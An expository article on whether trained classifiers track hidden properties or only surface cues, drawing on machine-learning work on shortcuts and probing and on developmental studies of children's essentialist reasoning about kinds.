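# Do learned classifiers track hidden properties or surface appearance?

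## What it means for a classifier to track a hidden property

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, to one of several categories. Many of the categories people care about depend on a hidden property, meaning a fact about a thing that its appearance usually indicates but does not guarantee. Examples include an animal's species, a metal's chemical composition, a patient's disease and the intent to deceive behind a statement. The classifier receives only surface cues, which are features readable directly from the input, such as colour, texture, outline, background or wording. A correct answer may therefore rest on evidence closely tied to the hidden property, or on a cue that happened to accompany it.

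People often look past appearances. Children of four or five tend to say that a porcupine altered to look like a cactus is still a porcupine, as the developmental psychologist Susan Gelman reports in *Childhood Essentialism*. Whether a trained classifier does anything comparable depends on how its answers change when appearance doesn't match the hidden property, and its score on ordinary examples doesn't measure that.

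### What training rewards

Nobody writes a modern classifier's rule by hand. Developers collect examples, attach a label to each ("gold", "not gold") and feed them to a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine the output. A loss function measures how far each output lies from the label. The training procedure shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the step many thousands of times. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the goal as finding a predictor f with a low expected loss:

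R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is the input, Y is the label, ℓ is the loss, and the average is over the distribution the training data come from. The formula includes the label but not the reason for it. Two rules that give the same answers on those data get the same score.

Developers usually check a trained network on a test set, a random portion of the data that they kept out of training. This catches a network that has memorised its examples, but not one that relies on the wrong cue, because the cue accompanies the category in the test set too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were also smaller. The network could therefore solve the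 task by using shape, location or the number of white pixels. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the researchers varied the positions, because it had learned location. A rule that works on the training data but fails when a cue stops accompanying the category is called a shortcut.

Sometimes a classifier scores better on its training data by using the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion network that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, perhaps based on information missing from the photograph, so the best-scoring predictor had to use it. In other cases, several rules fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks several times with the same data and design, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. The networks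 were equally accurate on held-out data but behaved differently on tests that departed from it. The researchers found this pattern in vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. So training may not produce a rule that follows the right property, even where such a rule would score as well as any other.

### Two tests of tracking

A better definition is based on how a classifier's answer responds to controlled changes. The classifier tracks a hidden property to the extent that it passes two tests.

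1. Change the appearance while the hidden property stays fixed. The answer should stay.
2. Change the hidden property while the appearance stays fixed. The answer should change, if the input holds other evidence of the property.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) turns the first requirement into the formal condition that changing irrelevant parts of an input should not change the prediction. A program that rates the mood of a sentence fails if changing the subject from "he" to "she" changes its rating. Varying the position of the stars and moons is the same kind of test.

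This requirement is too easy to meet on its own, because a program that answers "gold" to everything never changes its answer and so passes. The second test therefore checks that the answer changes when the true category does. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes how a classifier can fail this test by being too insensitive to changes that matter. Two inputs x and x* have different true categories, o(x) ≠ o(x*), but the network computes identical features from them, G(x) = G(x*). Since the decision depends only on those features, it must be the same for both inputs.

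To run either test, the tester must know from a source other than the classifier which edits leave the hidden property unchanged. This is easy to know when the edit moves a star across a picture and much harder when it rewords a lie. Edits can also go wrong. When Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared images with and without a chosen cue, they had to discard pairs in which the removal failed, altered other content or left conspicuous traces. A pass also covers only the kinds of change the tester tried.

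### Gold and fool's gold

Pyrite, or fool's gold, looks like gold to an untrained eye. Suppose a photograph of a gold nugget and a photograph of a lump of pyrite are identical, pixel for pixel. A classifier of photographs is a function from images to answers, so it must give both the same answer, regardless of the network's size or how long it was trained. The best it can do is choose the answer that is right most often. If 95 of every 100 lumps that produce this photograph are gold, the answer "gold" is right 95 per cent of the time but wrong for every piece of pyrite. These errors don't count against the classifier under the second test, since the photograph holds no other evidence, but a high score here isn't a sign of tracking either.

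Suppose the classifier also receives the lump's density. Gold is several times denser than pyrite, so their inputs differ and some function can separate them. Whether the trained network does so depends on the training data. If every yellow lump in the training set was gold and everything else was grey, colour alone predicts the label, and the network can minimise the loss without using density. The tests would reveal this. A gold nugget painted green, an example from Rakoczy and Cacchione's *Essentialism*, is still gold, so the answer should stay the same. If the nugget is replaced with pyrite that looks identical in photographs, the answer should change.

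Density, like colour, is a reading given to the classifier rather than the composition itself, but it stays tied to composition when colour does not. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam imagines a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes' day could have told from gold but that a modern laboratory distinguishes easily. Archimedes would have wrongly called it gold, and a classifier given only ancient measurements would make the same mistake, however well it used them. Tracking is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which lookalikes the classifier has to rule out. Density rules out pyrite, for example, but not every conceivable counterfeit.

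The same reasoning applies to a popular test of image classifiers, in which an object's shape suggests one category and its texture another. An outline is as visible as a surface pattern, so a network that goes by shape, as people usually do, does not necessarily have a deeper grasp of the category. In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke supposes that explorers find animals that look just like tigers but turn out on examination to be reptiles. These animals are not tigers, though they have the outline of tigers as well as the stripes. A network that switches from texture to shape may well become more reliable, but it still relies on a surface cue and would classify these reptiles as tigers.

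### Essences, belief in essences, and latent variables

Kripke asked what makes something gold or a tiger. If gold is the element with atomic number 79, he argues, then nothing without that number could be gold in any possible situation, whatever it looked like. Gold need not be yellow, however. If we learned that an optical illusion had made a blue metal look yellow, we would conclude that gold is blue, not that gold does not exist. Putnam reached a similar view by considering water. He imagines a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes passes every ordinary test for water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Putnam holds that this liquid is not water, and was not water in 1750, when no chemist on either planet could have told the difference. On his view, the word "water" refers to whatever shares the hidden structure of our local samples.

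Whether kinds have essences in this sense is a question about the world, and philosophers dispute it. deRosset (2011), in *Names and Natural Kind Terms*, objects that Kripke only defends the view against rivals and never gives a positive argument for it. For example, even if heat is in fact the motion of molecules, nothing in Kripke's account of how names work rules out heat in a possible world where matter is continuous and has no molecules. Putnam later moved away from the commitment to essences, and *Externalism without Essentialism* calls it untenable given how scientists classify. Species fit the view especially poorly. As Gelman notes, the members of a species share no identical inner property, and biologists distinguish species by interbreeding populations. Classifiers can be tested without settling this dispute, because the two tests require only a fact that appearance does not guarantee,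 such as whether a tumour is malignant.

Psychological essentialism is the claim that people believe members of a category share an unseen nature that makes them what they are. This belief can be false, as when someone takes caste to be a biological fact, and it can also have almost no content. The psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed in 1989 that a concept such as "tiger" contains an essence placeholder, a belief that something makes tigers tigers, without any account of what that something is. Rakoczy and Cacchione observe that most people, when asked for details, defer to zoologists or expect future research to supply the answer. Because the placeholder is so vague, psychologists cannot ask for it directly and have to infer it from people's judgements about altered or misleading cases. Gelman compares this to inferring that a planet exists from its pull on a nearby star.

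Believing in an essence and tracking one can each occur without the other. Archimedes could believe that gold has a hidden nature and still misclassify a counterfeit, while a set of scales can sort gold from pyrite without believing anything. A network that passed both tests would track the property, but the tests would not show whether it also had anything like a placeholder.

Statisticians also use "hidden", or "latent", to describe a variable that is not observed directly but is assumed to underlie the observed data. Such a variable can correspond to a disease, a nuisance or a visible feature such as colour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images from latent variables that set each object's shape, texture and colour. The network received only pixels, so the variables were hidden in the statistical sense, even though a person could see an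 object's colour in the image. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, used simulated images in which one latent variable stood for the biological sign of a disease and two others for confounding influences such as the patient's sex or the recruitment site.

### What a network represents and what its output uses

A network computes its answer in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from these activations. If the probe succeeds, the network represents the property, at least in the sense that the information can be extracted. The network's output may still not depend on that property. For example, the activations of a gold classifier could encode density while its output depends on colour instead.

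When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify images by one feature, probes could still recover the irrelevant features better than chance, so finding out what the output depends on requires an intervention. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, intervened on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A probe of BERT's activations could tell with 85 per cent accuracy whether a word began a phrase, where always guessing the more common answer would score 59. The researchers then removed from the activations every direction in which a linear probe could find this information, and BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Removing fine-grained parts of speech cut it from 94 to 12 per cent. Some of that drop came from the amount removed, since deleting the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56 per cent.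 Across the six grammatical properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance to the output. However, BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them where the researchers intervened.

A classifier can encode a feature in its early layers without carrying it through to its output, as Rane and colleagues found by comparing two skin-cancer networks. They inserted the image of a microscope lens into 40 per cent of one network's melanoma training pictures and none of the other's. When both networks were then given pictures containing the lens, the early layers of both encoded it. The network trained without the lens filtered it out in later layers, while the other carried it through to its output. A standard probe made this difference harder to see because it was partly measuring the pictures used for the audit. As the researchers made the lens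 and melanoma coincide more often in those pictures, the probe gave the lens more weight in the network trained without it, although that network could not have learned the association.

The reverse also occurs in language models, which can give a wrong answer when the right information is present inside them. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, had the small model Qwen2.5-3B report a value stated earlier in its prompt. When it chose a wrong value, a probe of its internal state recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent by chance. They call I(V; H) the available information and I(V; Y) the used information, where V is the correct value, H the internal state, Y the model's choice, and I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The used information can never exceed the available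 information, but it can be much less.

For images, a direct way to measure whether a classifier uses a cue is to remove the cue and see how the output changes. Wang and Lu take the network's score for its predicted class on the original picture and subtract its score for the same class on a matched picture without the cue. A positive difference means that the cue supported the prediction, even if the predicted class stays the same. They also found that a cue's influence spreads through the network. In later layers, replacing the activations at the cue's original location often no longer undoes its effect, so a failed attempt to erase a cue at one point does not show that the output does not depend on the cue.

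Both tests of tracking concern the classifier's output, so a hidden property that a probe can find in the activations is not tracked unless the output follows it. But its presence there may make the classifier easier to repair, because retraining only the last layer on balanced data might be enough to make the classifier use it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested this idea, including on medical data, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that such retraining can raise accuracy on the cases a classifier handles worst, but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to misleading cues.

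## How children and adults judge when appearance and category conflict

Psychologists apply both tests of tracking to people with cue conflicts, items in which two cues that normally agree point to different categories. They show or describe something that looks like a member of one category and give a name, a history or a fact about its insides that places it in another. They then record which cue the person's answer matches. Much of this work is with young children, who have not yet been taught in biology lessons to distrust appearances.

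### A flamingo, a bat and a blackbird

Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, studied property induction, or inferring that one thing has a property because another does. They used twenty sets of three pictures. One set showed a flamingo, a bat, and a blackbird that looked more like the bat. Twenty Stanford undergraduates read that the flamingo's heart has only a right aortic arch and the bat's only a left one, then chose which arch the blackbird's heart has. Choosing by category meant giving the flamingo's answer, since both are birds. Across all twenty sets, the students chose by category 86 per cent of the time, even though appearance favoured the other answer. When other students rated how alike the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 7, the lookalike pairs averaged 5.49 and the same-category pairs 2.46.

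Four-year-olds would not understand aortic arches, so the children heard simpler facts. For a set with a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark, the experimenter named the pictures "fish", "dolphin" and "fish" and had the child repeat the names. The child then learned that the first fish stays underwater to breathe while the dolphin pops above the water, and had to say how the shark breathes. The 19 children in this condition chose by category 68 per cent of the time. Seven did so on at least 15 of the 20 sets, and none followed appearance that consistently. In a repeat, the experimenters told 18 other children that both answers were good and asked them to pick the better one. These children chose by category 73 per cent of the time.

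Children in one control group saw only the third picture, heard its name and chose between the two facts. They were right 53 per cent of the time, close to chance, so prior knowledge of sharks does not explain the 68 per cent in the main experiment. A second control group saw all three pictures, but the experimenter called the shark a "dolphin", so that name and looks agreed. These children gave the matching answer 88 per cent of the time, so they found the inference easy. The 20-point gap between this group and the main experiment shows how far misleading looks still drew four-year-olds away from the category.

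The second control also shows what a change of name does when the picture stays the same. Children who heard the category name that conflicted with the third picture's looks gave it the lookalike's property 32 per cent of the time. Children who heard the lookalike's name for that picture did so 88 per cent of the time. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because two of the twenty pictures could not plausibly take the other name.)

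The children might have been matching pictures whose names sounded the same. To test this, Gelman and Markman gave 16 children different words for the two members of a category, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", or a narrower and a wider term, such as "rose" and "flower". These children chose by category 63 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a group that heard identical names for the same pictures. Matching sounds can't explain the 63 per cent, but the preference was weaker. Only one of the 16 children chose by category on at least seven of the eight sets, compared with five of the 16 who heard identical names.

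Children might instead do the same thing to any two objects with the same name. To test this, the experimenter put differently coloured dots on the first two pictures and asked which colour the third should get. Children matched the dot to the category 57 per cent of the time, which is not reliably above chance. This counts against a general habit of matching, though 57 per cent is not far from 63 per cent.

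The last control used properties that depend on appearance, such as weight. Children learned that the tropical fish weighs 20 pounds and the dolphin 100, and then chose a weight for the shark, for which the sensible answer follows looks. They chose by category 49 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for children who received no information about the other two animals. So four-year-olds as a group do not assume that things with the same name share every property. But the figure would have been close to zero if all of them had understood that weight goes with size. Four of the twenty children consistently followed looks, four consistently followed the category even though it was the wrong guide, and the other twelve were inconsistent.

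The results show that a stated category can outweigh appearance in a four-year-old's inferences. Psychologists disagree about whether children treat a shared name as a sign of a common nature or as one more similarity. The preference for category also doesn't seem limited to things that have a hidden nature. In *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, Gelman (1988) taught children new facts, such as that an apple has pectin inside, and asked which other things the facts applied to. Second graders, aged about eight, generalised more within natural kinds such as apples than within artifacts such as chairs. Preschoolers relied mostly on how similar the members of a category were.

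### Raccoons into skunks, coffeepots into bird feeders

A transformation task changes an object's appearance and asks whether it still belongs to its original category. The psychologist Frank Keil published the best-known versions in 1989. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a filmed demonstration of the method, gives the scripts. In one story, doctors shave some of a raccoon's fur, dye the rest black, bleach a white stripe down its back and implant a sac of smelly stuff. In another, they remove a coffeepot's handle and spout, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food. The child sees pictures from before and after the operation and says which of the two things it is now. An interviewer then asks the child why and challenges the answer. Two coders score each reply 1 if the child accepts the new category, 2 if undecided and 3 if the child insists on the original one.

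Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, a master's thesis, estimated Keil's average scores from his graphs:

| Average age | Biological kinds | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years 8 months | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| 7 years 6 months | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 years 9 months | 2.8 | 1.3 |

Children of every age accepted that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder. This is reasonable, since people classify simple artifacts largely by what they are for, and the operation changed what the coffeepot was for. With animals, older children were less likely to accept the change. The youngest tended to agree that the raccoon had become a skunk, while the nine-year-olds nearly always said it was still a raccoon.

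The age at which children deny that a change in appearance changes an animal's category also depends on how far apart the two categories are. Children of four or five judge that the porcupine made to look like a cactus is still a porcupine, but according to Gelman's review, children only judge that a raccoon cannot become a skunk at seven or eight. Young children may therefore recognise that an animal cannot become a plant before they recognise that one mammal cannot become another.

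According to Gelman and Markman, Keil also reversed the problem by telling children about an animal that looked exactly like a skunk but had a raccoon's heart and bones, and raccoon parents and babies. The youngest children called it a skunk. Children gave weight to what was inside only from about second grade.

Asplin repeated the surgery task with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults, and found the same pattern, but with far lower scores than Keil's. For familiar animals and plants, the average first answer scored 1.0 at seven, 1.35 at ten and 1.6 among adults, while artifacts stayed at about 1.0. Even the adults named the new animal more often than the old one. The most likely reason for the lower scores is that the interviews were conducted differently. Keil's interviewers knew what he expected, pressed children on their answers and often told them what kind of babies the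 animal would have. Asplin's interviewer did not know the hypotheses and followed a fixed script.

When that interviewer asked what kind of babies the altered animal would have, scores rose to 1.48, 1.73 and 2.27. Eight of the 45 participants consistently said that the animal had changed but that its offspring would be of the original kind. They may have taken "What is it now?" partly as a question about which word suits the animal's looks. One adult called a transformed animal a koala but, when asked why, said that it only looked like one. The evidence therefore supports Keil's trend with age better than it supports any particular age at which judgments shift.

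Asplin included animals that participants had probably never heard of, such as the hoatzin, a bird that uses its wings to climb trees. In the story, doctors made a hoatzin look like a goose. Participants said it was still a hoatzin about as often as they said familiar animals remained the same kind after such changes. They could not have been relying on remembered facts about hoatzins, so those who said it was still a hoatzin were applying a more general expectation about living things.

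### Removing the insides and changing the upbringing

In *Insides and essences*, Gelman and Wellman (1991) thought that Keil's surgery task underestimated young children. The task makes a child choose between two identities, which can be hard even for philosophers, and it never compares changing the outside with changing the inside.

The first test was whether children distinguish an object's insides from its looks. Children saw a pig, a piggy bank and a cow, and said which of the others looked most like the pig and which had the same kinds of insides. Six such sets gave twelve questions, so guessing would yield 6 correct answers on average. Three-year-olds averaged 6.96 and four-year-olds 8.80. They wrongly said that the pig and the cow looked alike about as often as they wrongly said that the pig and the piggy bank had the same insides. Many were also wrong about the details; one answer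 was that a balloon has little balloons inside. The children knew that insides can differ from looks without knowing what the insides were, much as Medin and Ortony's placeholder idea would suggest.

The main experiment on insides involved 17 four-year-olds and 14 five-year-olds. The experimenter asked them to imagine taking out a dog's blood and bones so that only the outside remained, or taking off its fur so that only the inside remained. After each change, the experimenter asked whether it was still a dog and whether it could still bark and eat dog food. The other items were a turtle, an egg, a banana, a car, a book and a pencil. Averaged over all seven items, children said that the thing had lost its identity 72 per cent of the time when its insides were removed and 35 per cent of the time when its outside was removed. They said that it had lost its ordinary functions 92 per cent of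 the time without its insides and 29 per cent of the time without its outside.

Two controls rule out simpler explanations of the children's answers. When the change was trivial, such as the dog standing up, only 12 per cent of the children's answers were that identity had changed, so they weren't saying that every change alters identity. For containers such as a jar or a refrigerator, only 17 per cent of answers were that emptying the object changed its identity, so they didn't think that removing an object's insides always changes what it is.

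The design still favours the insides somewhat. Gelman and Wellman compared removing an object's insides, such as a car's motor, with removing only its outermost layer, such as the paint, so some of the difference may reflect how much was missing. The items also included both animals and artifacts, so the result supports a belief that insides are important to many kinds of thing, not specifically a belief about animal natures. The children heard the changes described but did not see a convincing picture of the result, such as Keil's skunk, which may be why they did better than Keil's youngest group.

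A separate experiment tested whether children expect an animal raised among another species to keep the traits of its own. Children heard about Edith, a newborn cow who went to live on a pig farm, was cared for by the pigs and never saw another cow. They predicted whether Edith would grow up to have a straight or a curly tail, and whether she would moo or oink. Other stories placed a kangaroo among goats, a tiger among horses, a rabbit among monkeys and a mouse among dogs. The 25 four-year-olds in this condition predicted the physical features of the birth species 67 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, and its behaviour reliably more often than that. In control groups, where species and surroundings matched, children gave the expected answer 85 per cent of the time, so they knew that pigs oink and have curly tails and could have given those answers for Edith.

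To test whether the word "cow" had simply brought mooing and straight tails to mind, Gelman and Wellman asked 12 other children which features the animals already had as babies. The children attributed the adult physical features to the babies only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the same animals when grown. Since the name was the same in both cases, association with the name can't fully account for the difference. This argument is weaker for behaviour, because children said 87 per cent of the behaviours were present from the start.

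An experiment with seeds avoids the problem in another way. The experimenter spoke of "a seed that came from an apple", never of an apple seed, and said that someone planted it in a pot of flowers. Children with an average age of five years and one month expected the seed to grow into the kind of plant it came from on 6.0 of 7 items. A younger group, with an average age of four years and four months, scored 4.17. That is close to chance, but none of them was guessing. Seven of the twelve were right on all or all but one of the items, and the other five were wrong just as consistently. Gelman and Wellman suspect that these five had not yet learned what seeds are.

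Children can get Edith's tail right without understanding heredity. In *Like Father, Like Son*, Solomon, Johnson and colleagues (1996) report four studies of whether preschoolers understand how and why offspring resemble their parents, and conclude that they do not. Making the task easier and replacing fathers with mothers did not help. Gelman and Wellman say their findings fit an early grasp of biology but do not test it directly. A child may expect a calf to become a cow without knowing how its parents cause this, and psychological essentialism requires only that expectation.

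### Infants

If the expectation of a hidden nature did not depend on language or teaching, it might appear in the first year or so. Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers infer what they expect from how long they look. In a standard task, described by Lin (2024), two different objects come out one at a time from behind a screen. Infants who can assign the objects to different categories expect two when the screen drops, while those who can't have no expectation about the number. In related experiments reported in *Infants’ ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, Xu (1999) found that twelve-month-olds could use kind alone to tell that a duck and a car, or a cup and a shoe, were two objects. Younger infants needed to see one move independently of the other.

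*Object Individuation In The Absence Of Kind-Specific Surface Features* (Cacchione, Abbaspour and Rakoczy) considers the suggestion that this ability is an early form of essentialism, since infants who have it attend more to an object's kind than to its surface when judging its identity. But objects of different kinds, such as a toy duck and a toy car, also look different. *Why Not Just Features?* (Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer, 2020) questions the usual reading of these tasks and argues for an account based on visible features.

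Experiments on objects' insides address the question more directly. In *Animacy cues facilitate 10-month-olds' categorization of novel objects with similar insides*, infants saw a series of unfamiliar objects with different exteriors but similar interiors. They treated the objects as a group only if the objects had eyes on top. Spoons in place of the eyes did not have this effect, so not just any shared decoration would do. *Young Children’s Inductive Inferences Within Animals* cites findings that many eight-month-olds assume self-moving things with signs of life are not hollow, and that fourteen-month-olds expect objects with similar insides to behave alike.

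These infants link insides to life and behaviour, but they have not been shown to understand that an animal stays the same kind of thing when its appearance changes. Gelman's review therefore calls the infant evidence "provocative" and treats the age at which essentialism begins as an open question. There are similar findings with great apes, which can give an object's kind priority over its surface features, but the review calls the animal evidence still more "speculative and limited".

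### Other cultures and adults

The cross-cultural evidence is strongest for animals. Gelman reports that studies in widely different societies consistently find that people essentialise animal species, though their beliefs about what the essence is can vary. Native American Menominee children were more likely than children in three non-Native communities to treat blood as the carrier of an animal's nature. In a comparison of children aged three to six, those in the United States increasingly saw features as inborn and fixed with age, while those in China increasingly saw members of a category as alike. Gelman considers it largely unexplored how children in different cultures think such natures pass from one generation to the next.

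Experience can also change how children answer questions about animals. Gelman describes a study of five- and six-year-olds in which children who spoke one language, or two from birth, consistently expected an adopted animal to resemble its birth parents. Among children who had learned a second language after the age of three, about half did so, and the rest consistently chose the adoptive parents. Perhaps they had learned that speech depends on upbringing and assumed the same of animals' calls and bodies.

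Beliefs about groups of people vary much more. Vezo adults in Madagascar define their group by its work and religious practices. Vezo children did not copy this view and tended to treat the difference between Vezo and Karany people as inborn. However, they did not essentialise every named group, as they did not treat the difference between Vezo and Masikoro people this way.

Children can also treat a group as a real kind without believing that its members share a hidden essence. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, children aged four to nine heard general statements about a group. They then accepted group membership as an explanation of a member's traits 91 per cent of the time after biological statements and 84 per cent after cultural ones. Choosing by category, as children did with the flamingo and the blackbird, therefore does not by itself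 show that they believe in a hidden essence.

Adults do not always reason as essentialists either. Gelman notes that the same person can hold both essentialist and anti-essentialist beliefs, and that the essentialist ones may resurface when people have to answer quickly. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* finds that chemists and laypeople conceive of water differently, and argues that this flexibility is hard to reconcile with psychological essentialism. Putnam's claim that "water" refers to whatever shares a hidden structure may not describe how everyone uses the word.

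### Which test of tracking each task applies

The first test of tracking changes the appearance, and the second changes the hidden property.

| Task | What changes | What stays fixed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery on a raccoon | Looks and smell | Species | First |
| A skunk lookalike with raccoon insides and parents | Insides and parentage | Looks | Second |
| The same picture under two names | Stated category | Picture | Second |
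| Removing a dog's fur | Outer layer | Insides | First |
| Removing a dog's blood and bones | Insides | Outer layer | Second |
| A calf among pigs | Upbringing | Species at birth | First, with upbringing in place of looks |

The flamingo set also applies the first test in a looser form, since the two birds belong to the same category but look different, and the property should carry over from one to the other. A child who said that nothing ever changes would be right about the raccoon, but only in the way that a program that answers "gold" to everything is right about gold. The coffeepot question exposes this strategy, because the child would wrongly say that the bird feeder was still a coffeepot.

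In all the tasks in the table, the experimenter tells the child the hidden fact. The child hears that the shark is a fish or that the skunk started life as a raccoon, and only has to decide how much that fact matters. A photo classifier must instead find evidence of the category in the image. The closer human comparison is a child who has to sort unfamiliar things without being told what they are. Gelman notes that young children typically go by shape and other surface cues in that situation.

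## Whether labels, similarity or purpose explain the human results

The evidence that young children go by shape comes largely from experiments on naming. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds a U-shaped wooden object and called it "a dax". The children tended to accept other objects as daxes if they had the same shape, even if they were much larger or made of another material. Psychologists use the term "shape bias" for this tendency to name or classify objects by shape when shape and texture conflict. Mutsumi Imai and colleagues found in 1994 that shape can also outweigh category, as young children often extended a new word to a similar-looking object rather than to a different-looking one of the same kind.

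Children reason differently about an animal once an adult has told them its category. A pterodactyl looks like a bird, but two-year-olds who hear someone call it a "dinosaur" infer that it doesn't live in a nest. Gelman attributes the difference to the difficulty of categorising an odd-looking animal, which requires children to weigh competing cues, often without the necessary knowledge. Once a trusted adult has named the animal, they only have to make the inference. Her explanation assumes that children take "dinosaur" to name a kind of animal with hidden properties in common. On a rival account, they need not understand the word that way.

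### A shared name as one more matching feature

Vladimir Sloutsky and Anna Fisher proposed in 2004 that a name works on a young child much as a colour does. Two pictures that both go with the sound "bird" have one more feature in common, and the child infers from whichever picture is more similar overall. Their model, SINC (for Similarity, Induction, Naming and Categorization), scores the similarity of two items i and j as:

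Sim(i, j) = W^(1−L) × S^(N−k)

N is the number of visible features and k is the number that match, so N − k is the number of mismatches. L is 1 if the two items have the same name and 0 if they don't. Each visible mismatch multiplies the similarity by S, and a mismatch of names multiplies it by W, where S and W lie between 0 and 1. The probability that a child infers from one of two items is that item's similarity to the target, divided by the sum of both items' similarities.

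Suppose the blackbird that looks like a bat differs from the bat in one visible feature and from the flamingo in three. Let S be 0.5 and W be 0.1, with all these values chosen only for illustration. Without names, the blackbird's similarity is 0.5 to the bat and 0.125 to the flamingo, so the child gives the flamingo's answer 0.125/0.625 = 20 per cent of the time. When the experimenter calls the flamingo and the blackbird "bird" and the bat "bat", the similarity to the bat falls to 0.05, and the child gives the flamingo's answer 0.125/0.175 = 71 per cent of the time. This calculation includes no belief about birds, yet its result is close to the 68 per cent that Gelman and Markman observed.

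The model has some independent support, since young children, unlike adults, judge two things to look more alike when they have the same name. But its formula contains no term for the property being asked about, so it should make the same prediction for how a shark breathes as for what it weighs. Gelman and Markman's four-year-olds favoured category for breathing but not for weight. A defender could assume that children attend to different features for different questions, but would then have to explain how children know which features matter for each.

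Godwin and Fisher (2015), in *Inductive generalization with familiar categories*, tested the two accounts with words that describe an object without giving its category. In one set of pictures, a spotted dog appeared with a brown dog and a spotted cow. The child heard that the spotted dog had "zerb cells" inside and chose which of the other two had them. One group heard "dog" and "cow", another "the spotted one" and "the brown one", and a third only "this one". The table gives the percentage of the 160 children's choices that matched the first object's category, averaged over animals and artifacts.

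| Age | No names | Category names | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 60 | 37 |
| 4 | 55 | 80 | 32 |
| 5 | 66 | 79 | 38 |

Descriptions drew children of every age towards the lookalike, as the similarity account predicts. Category names made no difference to the three-year-olds, which counts against the claim that children are disposed from the start to treat names as signs of kinds. But the descriptions may have worked as hints, since an adult who says that "the spotted one" has zerb cells seems to be suggesting that the spots matter.

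Godwin and Fisher's other experiment used the same pictures without names, and its results fitted neither account well. Five-year-olds chose by category 81 per cent of the time, four-year-olds 61 per cent and three-year-olds 45 per cent, which is no different from guessing. Matching sounds cannot explain the five-year-olds' choices, because the experimenter gave them no sounds to match. The similarity account predicts that the three-year-olds would favour lookalikes, but they did not. They named 87 per cent of the pictures correctly, so they weren't confused about the pictures.

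### Ziblets and flurps

It is unclear what a child already knows about familiar animals, so Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher (2007), in *When Looks Are Everything*, invented two kinds of bug-like creature. Ziblets had more fingers on their wings than buttons on their bodies, and flurps had more buttons than fingers. A ziblet looked as much like a flurp as like another ziblet, so overall appearance didn't distinguish the two kinds. The rule required comparing two numbers so that children couldn't follow it by matching a single visible feature.

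Four- and five-year-olds learned the rule and sorted new creatures with about 95 per cent accuracy. They then heard a hidden fact about one creature and chose which of two others shared it. One belonged to the same category but looked different, and the other was a lookalike from the opposite category. The experimenter used no names at this stage. The children mostly chose the lookalike, although they could still sort the creatures correctly afterwards. They knew the categories but mostly did not use them to make this choice, much as a network can represent density while its output depends on colour.

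Susan Gelman and Sandra Waxman replied that ziblets and flurps were arbitrary groupings, like "evensies" and "oddsies", and that no natural kind depends on a ratio of fingers to buttons. They also suggested that children may have seen both as varieties of bug, so a fact about one could easily be true of the other. In *What's beyond looks?*, Sloutsky, Kloos and Fisher answered that the children had heard about much more than the ratio. The two kinds differed in habitat, temperament and blood chemistry, and ziblets had more fingers because they caught food with them. They argued that children who thought a fact applied to all the bugs should have chosen at random, but the children systematically chose lookalikes. More broadly, they complained that their critics had never specified what would make an invented category natural enough.

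In 2013, Gelman and Natalie Davidson argued that a category has a strong conceptual basis when its members share many connected properties, when the feature that marks it has a function, and when it differs deeply from the alternative. In their main experiment, ziblets were animals that ate grapes and flurps were machines that used electricity. The marks on their antennae were eyes for ziblets and bolts for flurps. Children chose by category 78 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent in a repeat of the 2007 experiment.

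Sloutsky, Deng and colleagues (2015) noted in *Conceptual influences on induction* that the new experiment differed from the old one in more than meaning. A visible mark had replaced the ratio, so children could get the "category" answer by matching marks. The experimenter had also shown a ziblet and a flurp together and pointed out the difference. To separate these influences, Sloutsky and colleagues ran the two missing combinations, with 24 four- and five-year-olds in each. In one, the marks were just round or sharp teeth, and children heard nothing about how the creatures lived. In the other, children heard about animals and machines but had to use the ratio. The table gives the percentage of choices by category in these experiments and in Gelman and Davidson's.

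| What children heard | Ratio rule | Visible mark and side-by-side contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Little about the creatures' nature | 27.5 | 66 |
| That ziblets are animals and flurps machines | 27 | 78 |

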